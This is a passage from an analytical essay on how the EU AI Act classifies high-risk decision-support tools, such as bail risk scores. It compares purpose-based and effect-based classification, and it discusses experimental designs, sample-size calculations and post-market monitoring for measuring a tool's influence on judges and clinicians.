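When a tool is classified also matters to the people whose cases it affects. Article 9 of the AI Act, included in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk tool to test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. If an authority classified a bail score as high-risk only after the score had shifted rulings, the tests would come too late for the defendants in those cases.

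Measuring a tool's influence can also mean experimenting on people with a great deal to lose. For real-world tests before a tool is sold, the Act generally requires the subjects' freely given, informed consent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*. An unconscious patient can't consent, and a man in a police cell may not feel free to refuse.

Supporters of an effect test can reply that a court that starts using an untested tool for every defendant is also experimenting, but without a comparison group. As long as nobody knows whether the tool helps, hiding its output in some cases puts no one at a predictable disadvantage. This reply weakens as evidence accumulates, because a hospital that knows a tool catches clots its physicians miss can hardly justify hiding the output from them.

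### The case for effect

A provider can write its tool's description to fit the exemption. It could say the tool "organises" a file when the tool actually puts the most damaging documents first. The European Commission compares the instructions with the sales material and technical documents, but a careful provider will use the same description in all of them.

The way people use a tool also changes over time. A benefits office might buy a tool to sort letters into folders, and two years later its staff might read only the first folder. Nobody has changed the software or its instructions, so its intended purpose and risk class stay the same.

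The same output also sways some people more than others, as it swayed beginners more than experts in the mammogram experiment. Defenders of the purpose test see this as a reason to leave influence out of the classification, since a provider can't control whether a hospital employs beginners. But drugs also affect people differently, and regulators still use trials to estimate the average effect and find the groups that respond badly. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can't specify how long a judge spends on each file the way a drug company can specify a dose.

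The AI Act takes some account of effects. When the Commission considers adding a use to the Annex III list, Article 7(2) requires it to look at how widely people use such systems, whether they have already caused harm and whether a person can override them. Evidence of effects can therefore put a category of tools on the list, while the exemption for a single tool depends mainly on its intended task.

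### How to measure influence

Withholding a tool's output in randomly chosen cases gives the most reliable estimate of its average influence, though it misses changes in rulings that cancel each other out. The tool still runs on the withheld cases and stores its recommendation, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment, so researchers can compare how often rulings match the recommendation when it is shown and when it is hidden.

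Recording each person's judgement before and after they see the tool's output shows who changed their answer and in which direction, but only for people who committed to an answer first. Some people change their minds on a second look anyway, so a randomly chosen group should reconsider without seeing the output.

Researchers can also compare defendants just above and just below the cut-off between two risk categories. If a court's tool labels defendants "high risk" at a score of 35% or more, those at 34% and 35% are almost alike apart from the label. A jump in detention between them suggests that the label influenced the judge, provided nothing else changes at 35%, such as the level of supervision required. A court could strengthen the comparison by randomly moving the cut-off slightly from case to case. Both methods show the label's effect only for defendants near the cut-off.

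Deliberately showing judges a worse score than the defendant deserves would be unethical. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem in a field experiment on college admissions. They built two models of similar accuracy, using slightly different past data, to score applicants from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applicants to a selective American university, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Among these, the researchers could compare admission rates when officers saw the higher score and when they saw the lower one. No applicant received a score from a model known to be inferior, although some received the lower of their two scores by chance.

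A court could do the same with two equally good risk scores. The design is attractive for sentencing because it needs no correct answer to compare rulings with. But it measures the effect of seeing one score instead of another, and can't show how judges would rule without a score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a result near zero is also ambiguous, because officers may have ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences.

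Their experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so a one-point effect would be about a quarter of their chance of getting in.

Logging overrides is the cheapest method and the weakest, because a low override rate could reflect either deference or agreement. Logs are more useful for spotting changes. If overrides fall from 12% to 3% while the tool and the cases stay much the same, someone should find out why. Logs can also reveal uneven patterns that a single overall rate would hide. Lee and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

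### When reliance grows or fades

Withholding the output case by case has a flaw that gets worse if reliance develops slowly. A judge who sees scores in half her cases gets only half the exposure she would have in normal use. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a person becomes more likely to agree with a tool the more often she has recently seen its output. Applied to agreement rates, the long-run error in such a trial is

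shortfall = (1 − share of cases with the output shown) × growth in agreement from full exposure.

Suppose a judge's agreement with a score rises by 5 percentage points when she first sees it, and eventually by another 20 if she sees it in every case and gets into the habit of agreeing. The full effect is 25 points. A trial that shows her the score in half her cases would eventually measure an effect of about 15 points, because she would develop only half the habit. Showing it in 90% of cases would reduce the underestimate from 10 points to 2, but the trial would need nearly three times as many cases for the same precision, because the score would be hidden in so few of them.

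If people lose patience with a tool, a trial that shows them its output in only half of cases will instead overestimate its lasting influence. In a second model, each wrong output a person sees makes her less likely to follow the next output. People in the trial see fewer wrong outputs than they would in normal use, so they keep following the tool more.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. One group always has the tool and another never does. People in a third group start using it at different, randomly chosen times, and people in a fourth stop at different times. Comparing these groups gives separate estimates of the immediate, habituation and skilling effects.

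This design needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it took about 175 to estimate the average effect more accurately than case-by-case withholding when full exposure added 20 points to agreement, and about 3,700 when it added 5 points. If physicians discuss the tool with each other, researchers may have to randomise whole hospitals. The method also assumes a fixed tool that gives a single recommendation, so it doesn't yet cover LLMs, whose output depends on what the user types and can adapt to that user.

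EU rules leave little time to observe slow changes before sale. Real-world testing is limited to six months, with a possible extension, according to activeMind.legal. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing scores faded over years.

### How many cases a trial needs

A trial can miss an important effect just because it is too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one rate to another at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

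n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the rate with the output hidden and p₂ the rate with it shown. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80% chance of detection.

Take a court that detains 30% of defendants when judges don't see a score. If the score raises this to 33%, the top of the formula is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211), or about 3.38. Dividing by 0.03² gives about 3,750 cases per group. The table applies the same calculation to other shifts:

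| Detention rate, score hidden | Detention rate, score shown | Cases per group | Cases in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 33,200 | 66,500 |
| 30% | 33% | 3,750 | 7,500 |
| 30% | 36% | 960 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 | 700 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A trial of about 1,900 cases, the size of the Dane County trial's first year, can reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more, though it might detect a smaller one by luck.

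These figures assume that researchers randomise individual cases. If they randomise judges instead, they must multiply the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per judge and ρ measures how similar one judge's rulings are to each other. With 50 cases per judge and a ρ of only 0.02, the required number almost doubles. Detecting a 3-point shift would then take about 150 judges in each group.

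### What size of shift is material

In a court system with 10,000 bail cases a year, a 1-percentage-point rise in detention means 100 more people jailed annually. The system would need to randomise all its cases for more than six years to have a good chance of detecting that rise. An effect can therefore be too small for most courts to measure and still be serious for the people it affects.

Setting the threshold for measured effect at zero would put nearly every useful tool in the strict category, even a keyword search that finds a forgotten precedent, and the exemption would rarely apply. The argument for zero is that a single changed ruling can send someone to prison.

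A single percentage threshold for all tools isn't much better. A tool that changes 5% of decisions on parking fines affects 500 people in 10,000, while one that changes 0.5% of bail rulings affects 50, yet most people would worry more about the 50. Article 7(2) likewise requires the Commission to consider, among other factors, how severe the harm could be and how reversible the outcome is, and it doesn't allow harm to health, safety or fundamental rights to count as easily reversible. A sensible threshold would be much lower for jail than for a fine, though no formula can determine exactly how much lower.

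The provider should also have to show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the tool's effect lies within the threshold. If finding "no significant effect" were enough to keep the exemption, a provider would do best to run a small trial. With 100 cases per group and a detention rate of 30% in both, the interval would stretch from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 13. Showing that the interval lies within a threshold of 3 points in either direction would take about 4,900 cases per group, even if the tool had no effect.

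### Purpose at entry, effect in monitoring

A mixed rule would classify a tool by its purpose before sale and then check its effect in use. The AI Act contains part of such a rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider of a high-risk tool must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. These include effective human oversight, so the provider has a good reason to track when users override the tool. Article 72 doesn't mention influence on decisions, but the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could cover it.

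This duty applies only to high-risk tools. A provider that claims an exemption because its tool merely prepares the file doesn't have to check later whether the tool sways the people who read that file. The law therefore doesn't require monitoring for the tools whose legal treatment depends most on an untested assumption about influence.

Exempt tools must still be listed on the public register. The Commission wanted to end that duty, but the Council and the Parliament both restored it during negotiations, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But a register entry doesn't show how the tool affects decisions.

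A trial that found a large shift in rulings might give an authority the "sufficient reason" it needs to re-evaluate an exempt tool under the procedure in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*. But the authority would still have to base its decision mainly on the tool's task, so a full mixed rule would probably require the legislature to amend the Act.

Such a rule needn't take a helpful tool away from anyone. Hospitals and courts often introduce software one department at a time, and they could choose the order at random. Departments still waiting for the tool would be the comparison group. If the shift exceeded the threshold for that kind of decision, the authority would reassess the tool, and any new duties would apply from then on.

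This would meet the main objection from each side, though not completely. Providers would know their duties at launch, but an exemption would be provisional, and after two years a company might have to produce records it had never kept. The tool would also affect some people before anyone measured its influence. It should therefore take less evidence to move a tool into the strict category than to move one out. A small average effect may hide decisions changed in opposite directions or a habit that is still forming, and wrongly exempting a bail tool does more harm than requiring a few unnecessary documents.

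Measuring the effect is harder in small courts, since one with 500 bail cases a year would need 15 years to detect a 3-point shift. Several courts could pool their data, but the average might hide one court where the judges follow every score. Article 72 also excludes law enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data, and the Commission counts criminal courts among these authorities when it classifies reoffending scores. Providers may therefore struggle to get data from criminal courts, where a changed ruling can mean prison.
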